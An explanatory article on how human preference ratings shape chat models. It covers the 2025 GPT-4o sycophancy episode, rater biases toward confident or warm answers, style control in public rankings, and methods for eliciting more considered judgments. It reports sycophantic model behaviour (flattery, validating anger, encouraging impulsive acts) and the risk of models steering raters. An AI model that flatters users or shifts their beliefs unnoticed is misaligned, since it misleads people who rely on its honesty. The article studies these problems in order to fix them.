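In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' reactions a larger part in training an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It released the update over 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

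OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback for answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous" (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

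OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and it published no test that isolates the effect of the thumbs. The episode is therefore suggestive evidence about what thumbs record, and clearer evidence about what happens when a company relies on them to decide whether a model is ready. Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The update also did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the users' approval and launched the model.

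OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The testers had no score to support their view, but they had worked with earlier models and knew the behaviour OpenAI wanted, so their feeling drew on relevant experience, much as the retired accountant's did. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, such impressions are hard to act on because odd models are common and testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad.

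After the episode, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when users' ratings are good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and let some volunteers try certain models early. In its first account of the episode, it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help if users tire of flattery. But the people in Cheng's experiments wanted to return to the model that took their side, so measuring satisfaction by continued use could reward sycophancy too.

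### Confident wording

Tone can distort judgments of plain facts as well as ratings of answers about the rater, where flattery is easiest to suspect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, including news summaries and how-to guides. A different group scored the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and misstatements of information from the request lowered it much less.

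The researchers then gave models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority, and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors again. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, more often in the assertive answers and less often in the cautious ones. They marked more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary answers, although by the researchers' count the cautious answers contained fewer than the ordinary ones. The cautious answers tended to be short, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

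Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. This alone doesn't show that confident wording raises the score, because good answers may sound more confident. The error counts are better evidence, because the team varied the tone and had its own count for comparison. But the instructions changed more than tone. The cautious one raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the team had to exclude the refusals.

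People may lose their reputation if they are confidently wrong, so it is often sensible to rely on a confident tone when judging what they say. But one line of instructions can make a language model sound just as confident, regardless of how accurate its answers are. Raters who treat confidence as a sign of accuracy may therefore misjudge a model's answers.

Asking raters to score accuracy separately doesn't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that belonged to a different request. The workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts independently of the request. The researchers suspect a bad first impression influenced the other marks. Similarly, a rater who dislikes the blunt tone of answer B may also doubt its figures.

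### Why raters want different things

Earlier studies found that raters favour longer answers on average, but individual raters often disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets that keep each rater's verdict. MultiPref has four ratings for each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2 has helpfulness scores from three to five people for each answer. Raters preferred different answers, and at least one had more than a slight preference, in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2.

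The researchers read samples of these pairs and labelled the likely causes. A pair could have several, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request could mean different things | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
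| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals (four kinds, counted separately) | 4–20% | 0–4% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences, and comparatively few from mistakes. The frequencies support this, but the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and didn't ask the raters. A rater who seems to prefer a short answer may have found a mistake in the long one, or may have been too tired to read it. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other when they labelled the same pairs.

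The first row applies to the business plan, because raters have to guess whether the writer wanted encouragement or a warning. A clearer request would remove that kind of disagreement, but it wouldn't help if one rater had overlooked the flaw. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, similarly distinguishes causes in the material, the task design and the people doing the task. It also separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn.

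### Tools that list what a dataset rewards

A researcher who tests only for length or sycophancy may overlook other influences. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need a list of features in advance. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that represents each text with a few of the many features it has learned, then finds which features predict people's choices and describes them in plain language. In seven datasets, a small number of these features accounted for most of black-box models' success at predicting people's choices. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, gives "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers" as an example of a feature.

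The method also separates the preferences that a dataset can reveal from those that raters express in it. If both answers in every pair are equally warm, finding no effect of warmth doesn't show that raters are indifferent to it. The method can also expose preferences that a developer wouldn't want to train on. LMArena users, for example, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples, safety improved by 37% without reducing general performance.

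Feedback Forensics, an online tool, starts from a list of possible preferences, such as "a response in list format is preferred". For each one, a language model decides which pairs it applies to and predicts the human choice by following it. The tool then calculates

strength = 2 × (accuracy − 0.5) × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs that the preference applies to, and accuracy is the share of those pairs where it predicts the choice correctly. Suppose a preference for praise applies to 20% of pairs and predicts 80% of the choices there. Its strength is 2 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.12. A preference for longer answers that applies to every pair and predicts 56% of choices has the same strength. It helps to look at relevance and accuracy separately, because a large effect in a few conversations can have the same strength as a slight effect in all of them.

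The patterns these tools find can mislead. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and others showing that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic. If the warmer answers in a dataset are also less accurate, raters who like warmth will appear to like mistakes.

### Style control in public rankings

The same problem affects public rankings of models. In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental, conversation-tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to Chatbot Arena, where it reached second place. The version Meta released publicly ranked far lower. The votes may have accurately shown what people liked, but many readers of the ranking wanted to know which model gave better answers.

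Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, who worked on the site, had introduced a partial correction in August 2024. An ordinary ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate each model's strength from its wins and losses. Style control adds the difference in style between the two answers:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A's model − strength of B's model + γ × style difference

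The style measures were length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Length had the largest effect, with a γ of about 0.25, compared with about 0.03 or less for each of the others. With these effects removed, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

Suppose a model beats its rival in 60% of votes, a gap of 0.41 in log-odds. If the model's longer answers account for 0.25 of that 0.41, then 0.16 remains, and we would expect the model to win about 54% of votes if the answers were equally long.

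The correction can remove too much. If an answer is longer because it explains a flaw that the other answer missed, the correction will attribute some of the credit for finding the flaw to length. It can also remove too little, because it adjusts only for the features on its list. The original version did not adjust for warmth, though the Arena team later tried adding measures of emotional tone and emoji. Using a single γ for length also assumes that everyone values length equally, which Zhang's data contradict. And adjusting for headings can't correct the votes of people who missed a confidently stated mistake.

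### A two-by-two test

An experiment can avoid many of these problems by varying features separately. Answers A and B differ in both tone and accuracy, so a rater might choose A because it is warmer or because they missed the flaw. Adding a warm answer that names the flaw and a plain one that doesn't separates these explanations.

The table shows invented results for two teams of raters. For each comparison, 200 raters from each team choose between two of the four answers.

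| Comparison (invented counts) | What differs | First team: votes for the first answer | Second team: votes for the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (warm, misses the flaw) or B (plain, names it) | Both | 120 | 120 |
| Warm or plain, when both name the flaw | Warmth | 138 | 120 |
| Warm or plain, when both miss it | Warmth | 138 | 120 |
| Names the flaw or misses it, when both are warm | Accuracy | 120 | 100 |
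| Names the flaw or misses it, when both are plain | Accuracy | 120 | 100 |

Only A is warm, and only B names the flaw. Both teams prefer A to B by 120 votes to 80, so that comparison alone can't distinguish them. But the first team also prefers answers that name the flaw. For this team, warmth adds ln(138/62), or 0.80, to the log-odds that an answer wins, and naming the flaw adds ln(120/80), or 0.41. A therefore leads by 0.39, which gives it a 60% chance of winning. For the second team, warmth adds 0.41 and naming the flaw adds nothing.

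A developer should respond differently to the two teams' results. The first team's favourite is the warm answer that names the flaw, so offering that answer would satisfy both preferences. The second team's votes don't show whether the flaw matters. Those raters may have missed it or not cared about it, and the developer would need to point it out to learn which.

The effect of warmth might also depend on accuracy, so it is worth testing in answers that name the flaw and, separately, in answers that don't. If warmth gained many votes in the first case but few in the second, raters would seem to dislike harsh criticism more than they enjoy warmth in general. Cheng's results on friendly and machine-like answers hint at this pattern.

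The experiment also needs a sound version of the plan. Some raters may like criticism because it seems clever, and on a flawed plan they would look like careful judges. If they still prefer the critical answer for the sound plan, they are responding to the criticism and not to its accuracy. The experiment should also use more than one plan, because raters may know about cash flow but not about leases. A comparison with 200 votes has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so detecting small differences would require more raters.

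The four answers are hard to write because a language model that makes an answer warmer may also soften the warning or move it to the end. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the experiment should check that both versions make the same claims, and the answers should be about the same length. Standard measures of emotional tone are a weak check on warmth because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, they may give similar scores to two supportive replies that differ in how soon and how strongly they validate the person.

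### When warmth is a merit

Marking the first team down for liking warmth may seem unfair. A person who feels attacked may stop reading before she gets to the flaw, and a friendly answer may give her the confidence to fix it. If the ratings are meant to show which advice people can use, warmth is a relevant feature for raters to reward. When a person wants only comfort, how the answer makes her feel may be most of what matters.

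This defence works better for a kind tone than for undeserved praise. In Cheng's first experiment, a friendly style didn't change people's views about who was right, but affirming their behaviour did. A warm answer can still tell the woman that her business will run out of money in its fourth month, whereas Answer A leaves her believing that it won't.

Researchers can also test whether warmth makes advice more useful. They could give each of the four answers to people who have written business plans and count how many fix the flaw. If more people fix it after the warm answer that names it than after the plain one, that would be good evidence that raters are right to value warmth. It would not justify giving warmth twice as much weight as naming the flaw, as the first team did. Some of those raters may have thought the flaw was minor, and might choose differently if they knew it would close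 the business.

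## Test whether further thought changes the rating

The fourth check tests whether further thought changes a rating. Researchers can tell raters how serious the flaw in the business plan is and then ask for a new rating. They can also give raters more time, ask them for reasons or let them talk to each other.

### How to compare two verdicts

Some raters will change their choice even if nothing happens between the two ratings, so the test needs a comparison group. In this invented example, three groups of 200 raters choose between A and B twice. In each group, 120 raters choose A the first time.

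| What happens before the second verdict (invented figures) | Switch from A to B | Switch from B to A | Final votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, apart from a week's wait | 24 | 24 | 120 |
| Ten more minutes with the plan and both answers | 36 | 20 | 104 |
| A note saying that the business will run out of money in its fourth month | 70 | 6 | 56 |

The first group shows how often raters switch for no particular reason. In the second group, A loses only 16 votes, which could be chance. In the third, it loses 64, so many of the raters who chose A had apparently missed or underestimated the flaw. Fifty raters read the note and still choose A, perhaps because they care more about encouragement or don't believe the note.

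People may also take the note as a hint about which answer the researcher wants. To check this, a fourth group could read an equally prominent note about a trivial problem, such as a spelling mistake in the plan. If as many people in this group switched to B, they would probably be following the hint.

A change of mind doesn't show that the second verdict is better than the first. To test whether it is, researchers have compared people's second verdicts with correct answers, their other choices, and what they later did.

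### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

Careful judgments take time. Someone can give a recorded lecture a thumbs up in a second but may need five hours to check its facts. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) wanted to collect many quick judgments and a few slow ones, then train an algorithm on both to predict what a person would conclude after careful thought. If this worked for preference ratings, a developer could keep collecting quick ratings and estimate what raters would say on reflection.

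The team designed two tasks. In the first, people judged which of two quantities was larger, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. These puzzles, called Fermi questions, require rough mental arithmetic, and people had to answer without looking anything up. In the second, people judged whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true. They could search the web, and the team took the correct answers from PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation.

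In both tasks, people gave a probability that the statement was true. For Fermi questions, they had 15 seconds for a first answer, 60 more to revise it, and another 180 to revise it again. For political statements, the limits were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. People could stop early, so some "slow" judgments took less than half a minute.

After a pilot with paid online workers, the team switched to volunteers because it had struggled to find a payment scheme that encouraged effort without tempting workers to look up the answers. The volunteers gave 18,577 judgments on 2,379 Fermi questions and 7,974 judgments on 1,769 political statements.

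Many first answers were close to 50%. With more time, people became more confident in one direction or the other, and they were less likely to change an answer they had been confident in from the start. Their slow judgments were significantly more accurate than their fast ones, but the improvement was smaller than the team had hoped.

The algorithms then had to predict people's slow judgments. To imitate a cheap dataset, the team hid most of the slow judgments during training, leaving only about 3% in the most extreme version. They also hid most people's own quick answers to the test questions, which made the task harder. The table gives the mean squared error (the average squared gap between the predicted and actual judgments), so lower is better.

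| Prediction | Fermi, all slow judgments | Fermi, about 3% | PolitiFact, all slow judgments | PolitiFact, about 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Best algorithm tested | 0.098 | 0.112 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| People's average answer to true or false statements, with the truth known | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

An error of 0.098 means that predictions typically missed by about 31 percentage points, compared with 37 for always predicting 50%. With most of the slow judgments hidden, the best algorithm for Fermi questions lost about a third of its advantage over the 50% guess, which is mildly encouraging for the plan to rely on quick judgments. On the political statements, predictions were only slightly better than the 50% guess even before those judgments were hidden.

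Evans and colleagues concluded that their data had serious limitations. Quick and slow judgments were too similar for an algorithm to learn much about how thought changes an answer. Half of the participants answered five questions or fewer in each task, and the team couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally skilled. There were also too few questions for an algorithm to learn which kinds people find hard. One of the two best methods used only everyone's answers to a question, ignoring the person and the question's wording, so it couldn't predict anything about a question that nobody had answered.

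Both tasks had correct answers, unlike many preference ratings. The team also tried a task closer to preference rating, in which researchers said how useful a machine learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

Ought, a non-profit research organisation that ran the project with researchers at Oxford, has since discontinued the website that collected the data. On its *Predicting Slow Judgments* page, Ought describes the work as a step towards training fast systems to predict the judgments people make with more and more help. Language models have improved greatly since 2018 and could now supply some of the knowledge that the algorithms lacked. But the right answer can be a poor prediction of what a person will conclude. When Evans and colleagues predicted that everyone would reach the correct answer with full confidence, the error was 0.216 for Fermi questions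 and 0.242 for political statements, far worse than always predicting 50%.

Nobody seems to have released a large dataset in which the same people judge assistants' answers both quickly and slowly. Instead, some researchers have tried to help raters notice more. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read critiques written by a model. A similar critique could point out the cash-flow problem to a rater, although she would still have to judge whether the critique was right.

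### What people choose after a night or a week

Economists have tested the effect of extra time more directly. In a stated-choice experiment, people choose between described options, such as two vaccines with different prices and levels of protection. Researchers estimate how much people value each feature, usually with a logistic formula much like the Bradley–Terry model. Since nobody has to pay, people often say they would pay more than they really would. Economists call this hypothetical bias, and some try to reduce it by giving people time to think.

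Cook, Whittington and colleagues (2007), in *Reliability of Stated Preferences for Cholera and Typhoid Vaccines*, let half of the people they surveyed in Hue, Vietnam, think overnight. These people made fewer inconsistent choices and were willing to pay less on average. Cook, Jeuland and colleagues (2012), in *Giving Stated Preference Respondents "Time to Think"*, found a similar effect in four countries. After a night to think, people's willingness to pay fell by about 40%, and they were more certain of their answers. Most of them had used the time to consult their spouse or family, so the change may be due as much to conversation as to private thought.

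In *Mimicking Real-Life Decision Making in Health*, Veldwijk, Viberg Johansson and colleagues asked middle-aged Swedes what kinds of genetic risk they would want to hear about if a research project discovered them. Some people answered at once, and others had a week to think. Those who had a week chose more consistently and weighed the features of the risks differently. Among those who answered at once, the analysis put about a third in a group that, oddly, preferred to hear about diseases they were less likely to get and could do nothing to prevent. No such group appeared among the people who had a week, which suggests that some of the immediate answers came from confusion. Yet people in both conditions felt equally certain, averaging 5.5 out of 7.

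A quarter of the people who started the week-long version did not finish it. They resembled the others in age, education and health, but they may have been less careful. If so, those who remained would look more consistent even if the week had no effect on anyone.

These studies measured what people said they would do, but Tilley, Logar and Günther (2017) could compare answers with behaviour. They asked people in South Africa how much money they would accept for using a toilet and bringing urine to a collection point, and then a real programme offered such payments. People had named far less than it took to persuade them. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reports that those who had 24 hours to think had named even lower amounts, so the extra time made their answers less accurate.

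Haghani and colleagues reviewed 56 articles on ways to reduce hypothetical bias, and they treat this as an apparent exception to otherwise fairly consistent results. But most of those results show only that people named a lower price after thinking. The lower price is probably an improvement, since people tend to overstate what they would pay, but it is weaker evidence than a check against real behaviour. Extra time does seem to make people's choices more consistent, but there is much less evidence that it brings those choices closer to what people really want.

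### Thinking harder about the same facts

Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, had 128 people each make 60 choices between two stocks. Each time, participants saw four experts' predictions of whether each stock would do well, and how often each expert had been right before. Every choice had a best answer, and all the relevant facts were on the screen. The researchers told some participants to decide intuitively and quickly, and the others to reflect and take their time.

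In one of the choices, all the experts but one disagreed about which stock was better. An expert who was right 87% of the time favoured stock A, while two experts with records of 76% and 60% favoured B. Someone who counts experts will choose B. The researchers' standard multiplies the odds that each expert is right, treating the experts as independent:

A: 0.87/0.13 ≈ 6.7

B: 0.76/0.24 × 0.60/0.40 ≈ 3.2 × 1.5 ≈ 4.8

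A is therefore the better choice. By this standard, people who decided quickly were right 87% of the time and took 5.6 seconds per choice on average. People who reflected were right 91% of the time and took 9.2 seconds.

Forst and Glöckner also used participants' choices, response times and confidence to compare several models of how people might combine the predictions. The model that best described most participants in both groups was one in which people weigh all the evidence together until one option fits best. Participants who reflected were no more likely to work through the experts one by one, and apparently combined the predictions in much the same way as the others, but a little more accurately.

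This supports giving raters more time when the facts are in front of them. But the improvement was only four percentage points, and reading two answers about a business plan is harder than reading eight plus and minus signs. A rater who thinks longer about A without rereading the plan will still be working from incomplete information.

### When giving reasons makes a choice worse

The best-known evidence against reflection is a 1991 study of strawberry jam by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler. They had 49 students taste five jams that trained tasters had already ranked for *Consumer Reports*. Before rating the jams, some students listed their reasons for liking or disliking each one, while the others listed reasons for something unrelated. The ratings of students who had analysed their reasons had an average correlation of only 0.11 with the trained tasters' ranking, compared with 0.55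 for the other students.

A student who disagrees with experts about jam hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Wilson and colleagues avoided this objection in a later experiment, published in 1993, by asking students how they felt about their own choices. Each student chose a poster to take home, and those who had first written down reasons were less satisfied with their poster a few weeks later.

Wilson and Schooler argue that people write down reasons that are easy to put into words, even if these had little to do with how much they originally liked something. They then adjust their opinion to fit the reasons. For example, a student who enjoyed a jam may find its lumps easier to write about than its flavour, and so decide that she dislikes it.

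The effect of further thought seems to depend on the task. In 2000, John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like advertisements but better at estimating the lengths of rivers. People can break down the river problem into steps, but the appeal of an advertisement is harder to analyse.

A 2015 experiment with 399 people did not support a stronger claim against deliberation, that people make better complex choices when something distracts them from thinking about the options. Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues had made that claim in 2006. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues, who ran the 2015 experiment, concluded that the earlier positive results came from studies with small samples.

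A rater comparing business advice has to do both kinds of task. Finding the cash-flow problem requires analysis, so writing reasons may help her notice it. She may find it harder to explain why one answer seems condescending or suspiciously smooth, so she may give these qualities too little weight and might write instead about headings and length, which are easy to describe. A researcher could test this by asking a random half of the raters in the earlier two-by-two experiment to write reasons. If writing reasons helps, those raters should vote more often for the answers that name the flaw.

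### Ways to collect better-considered ratings

Researchers have tried several ways to get raters to think more before or after they choose. Some improve the choice between two answers, while others replace it with a statement of what a good answer should do.

| Method | What the rater does | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Explains her choice | She may invent the reasons afterwards |
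| Reflexive annotation | Describes how her background and parts of the text shaped her verdict | It takes time and may expose painful experiences |
| Training on a criterion | Practises a rule, then applies it | She may tire, and her ratings will reflect the rule |
| Guided exploration or dialogue | Works through the considerations with a language model | The model may steer her |
| Values and criteria | Says what a good answer should do | Someone has to combine conflicting criteria |
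| Group deliberation | Discusses the answers before voting | One person's view may spread |

The simplest addition is to ask raters for written reasons, as Nvidia did for HelpSteer3-Preference. Another person can then check whether a rater mentioned the flaw, but her reasons don't prove that it influenced her, since people in choice-blindness experiments defend answers they had rejected. *Choice experiment selection of tourism destinations in a dual process theory framework* describes a model of choice in which people quickly arrive at a first answer and later deliberation may only justify it.

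Telling raters early that they must explain their choices may reduce this risk. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people tend to consider both sides more fairly if they know in advance that they must explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. People who learn this after making up their minds tend to defend the view they already hold. A developer should therefore tell raters before they read the answers, and avoid revealing which answer it hopes they will choose.

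### Asking raters where their verdicts come from

In reflexive annotation, raters give a different kind of reason. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowdworkers to judge the fairness of short texts. The workers first described their social identities and thought about how these affect them in general. For each judgment, they then said which parts of their background felt relevant, highlighted the words that had influenced them, and wrote a short explanation. A rater judging the business plan might disclose that her own shop had failed and that she reacted strongly to the sentence about cash.

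A developer could learn something from this that a click doesn't record, especially if several raters with similar experience noticed the same problem. Arzberger and colleagues report that the exercise encouraged slower deliberation and led some workers to change their view or admit they knew too little. But the study was mainly qualitative and doesn't show that the workers' final judgments were better than ordinary ones. Some workers found it emotionally demanding to write about themselves.

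The task took 32 minutes on average, including the introduction and two rounds of judgment, which comes to about £4.80 per person at the study's rate of £9 an hour. A company could not afford this for every comparison, but it could for a small sample of contested ones.

### Training raters to apply a criterion

A developer can also decide what raters should judge and teach them to do it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with a driving game. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for collecting a coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People compared two short stretches of driving.

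A person can sensibly compare two stretches of driving in more than one way, such as by adding up the points earned in each or by judging how far each driver departed from the best possible driving. A stretch in which the driver collects a coin while heading away from the destination can be the better one under the first rule but not under the second. If people follow one rule and the algorithm assumes the other, it will misinterpret their choices.

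The researchers tried three ways of getting people to follow a chosen rule. They showed one group the relevant calculations, trained another to apply the rule, and changed only the wording of the question for a third. The calculations and the training both brought people's choices close to the rule, but rewording the question helped only in some cases. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers trained people on one task and asked them to apply the rule to a new one. The training no longer worked for one of the rules, and the researchers suspect that combining the two tasks was too tiring.

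Raters of text also get tired, and one who has to remember a long rule while reading two long answers may stop applying it by the end of her shift. Ratings made by applying a rule reveal little about what raters value, so training raters to apply one suits only developers that have already decided what to reward.

### Exploring a question before answering it

Some researchers use language models to show people considerations that a quick comparison leaves out. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that presents an open question as a series of decisions that shape the answer. For the business plan, the first decision might be whether the woman wants help improving the plan or deciding whether to start the business. A rater could then see what kind of answer follows from each choice.

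The team tried the system with 15 participants, who worked on philosophy, poetry or the rating of assistants' answers. The last group first ranked or rated four answers to a controversial or risky request, then described in writing how an assistant should respond. They wrote a second description after using the system to explore the decisions. Participants said the system helped them see the assumptions and alternatives behind an answer. But everyone used the ordinary method first, so practice may also have improved the second attempt.

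Ye and colleagues also cite evidence that AI assistants can shift people's beliefs without their noticing. This is a particular problem if a developer trains a model on ratings that the same model helped people think through. If the model left out the question of cash flow, raters might reflect at length and still choose A, and the developer would mistake their choice for independent support.

### Asking for values instead of choices

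Moral graph elicitation also begins with a conversation, but participants describe the values that should guide an answer. Each participant considers a difficult request, such as a user's request for advice about abortion, and a chatbot helps her put into words what the assistant should pay attention to. Participants then read about someone who moves from one value to another and vote on whether that person has become wiser. The votes connect the values in a network, called a moral graph, that shows which values people tend to regard as improvements on others.

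*OpenAI x DFT* is the organisers' account of the first trial, which OpenAI funded and which had 500 participants sampled to represent the US population. The organisers report that the process helped to bridge disagreements on divisive topics. The process comes unusually close to asking for considered judgments, since people vote on whether a change of mind would be an improvement. But they can vote quickly too, and a persuasive story could make almost any change sound wise. The trial also doesn't compare the results with what the same people would have chosen in ordinary ratings.

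OpenAI's CoVal project asks people for more specific criteria (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). About 1,000 people from 19 countries each saw up to 20 requests that involved a conflict of values. For each request, they ranked four answers, then rated six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). They could also write and rate their own criteria. After the team removed unusable entries, such as "I like this", 986 requests and around 15,000 criteria remained.

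One request asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Some people wanted arguments for and against it, while others wanted evidence from real trials. The full dataset keeps conflicting criteria, and a shorter version keeps up to four popular and compatible ones for each request. To score an answer with the full version, the team adds up the weights of the criteria it meets, then divides by the highest achievable total:

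weight of a criterion = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

A criterion with an average rating of 6 from 16 people gets a weight of 12, which is 6 times the fourth root of 16. A criterion that only its author saw and rated 8 gets a weight of 8. The formula therefore gives more weight to widely rated criteria without letting the number of raters dominate.

The participants ranked the answers before they rated or wrote criteria, so some of the criteria may be justifications invented afterwards. But the team also tested whether the criteria predicted new choices. In a second study, 982 people, including 297 newcomers, ranked three answers to each of a sample of requests. The three were the crowd's earlier favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only for general helpfulness and clarity.

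The answer with the higher score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, among both newcomers and returning participants. The scores also agreed with the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of pairs. The criteria therefore describe something that people respond to, not just one person's excuses for one choice. They could still describe a shared first reaction. To find out whether stating criteria changes people's minds, the team would have to have participants rank the same answers again afterwards.

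Public input of this kind can also change written rules directly. OpenAI compared participants' preferences from the earlier stage of the project with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others, and set some aside because of its principles or practical limits.

### Discussion between raters

Discussion can give a rater facts and arguments she would not have thought of alone. In a 2018 study by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues, 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer to each. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individuals' answers.

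Discussion might also improve ratings of business advice if one rater knows about cash flow and can explain it to the others. OpenAI's summarization researchers agreed much more often on comparisons they had discussed. But people may also agree after discussion because they gave in to a confident colleague. Jan Lorenz and colleagues found in 2011 that showing people each other's estimates made the estimates more similar without making the group more accurate.

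Discussion can also strengthen a view that most of the group already holds. In a study that David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie reported in 2007, about sixty people from two Colorado cities, one mostly liberal and the other mostly conservative, discussed three political questions with others from their own city. The liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, and private opinions within each group became more alike. Raters who all like warm answers may likewise find new reasons to like them through discussion.

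A developer can reduce this danger by mixing people with different views and having each rater vote privately before and after the discussion. It should also compare several groups. If five people all choose B because the first speaker did, their votes reflect only one person's opinion.

### Whether fewer considered ratings are worth the money

Most of these methods produce fewer ratings for the same money. Spreading a task over several days almost doubles the time each person needs, according to *Improving Patient Preference Elicitation by Applying Concepts From the Consumer Research Field*. Group discussion costs even more, because several people spend time on the same pair. The expense is worthwhile only if quick ratings have errors that collecting more of them won't correct.

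Suppose a considered rating costs ten times as much as a quick one, and a developer wants to know what share of raters would prefer A on reflection. It can buy 1,000 quick ratings or 100 considered ones. If p is the share who choose A, n is the number of ratings, and bias is the gap between the quick and considered shares, then

expected squared error = bias² + p(1 − p)/n

With p near one half, the typical error from chance is 1.6 percentage points for the quick ratings and 5 for the considered ones. The quick ratings are clearly better if reflection wouldn't change the overall share, but if it would change the share by more than about 4.7 points, the considered ratings give the better estimate, even though there are so few of them. In the invented experiment with the note, reading about the flaw reduced A's share by 32 points, from 60% to 28%.

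The formula covers one pair of answers, but a reward model has to learn about many different requests. If the developer spent the whole budget on a few carefully judged pairs, the model would have little to learn from. A mixture of quick and considered ratings, as Evans and colleagues proposed, is therefore still attractive, as long as the developer chooses the pairs for careful judgment at random or accounts for how it chose them. If the developer sends only difficult pairs to careful raters, it can't assume that people would change their minds equally often about easy ones.

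### Whether the trained models are better

Nobody seems to have shown yet that considered ratings produce a better chat assistant than quick ratings bought with the same amount of money. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present their methods as ways to improve the reward functions that algorithms learn, but they tested people's choices in a driving game. Hitzig and colleagues used CoVal's criteria to compare existing models.

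In 2024, Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues reported on Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a model's behaviour. Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well on language, mathematics and helpfulness. But the participants voted on short statements without a structured discussion, and the project compared two sets of principles, so it doesn't show that more reflection would have produced a better model.

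To test this, a developer could spend half its budget on quick ratings and half on considered ratings of similar requests. It would train one assistant on each set in the same way and give both to people with real business plans. As in the proposed test of warm advice, the developer should count how many of these people fix the flaws in their plans. It should also ask the whole group months later whether the advice was good.

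## Work out what a reward model learns from mixed ratings

Until someone runs that comparison, developers will keep training on a mix of considered ratings and ratings that reflect feelings. A short calculation shows what a reward model would learn from that mix.

### Two sources behind one choice rate

Suppose a share q of the ratings of A and B follow feeling and the rest follow considered judgment. Let Δa be B's lead over A in the raters' feelings (a for affective) and Δc its lead in their judgment. A negative number means that A is ahead. The share of ratings that go to B is then

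P = q·σ(Δa) + (1 − q)·σ(Δc)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. With enough ratings of this pair, the reward model fits the log-odds of the observed rate:

r(B) − r(A) = ln(P / (1 − P))

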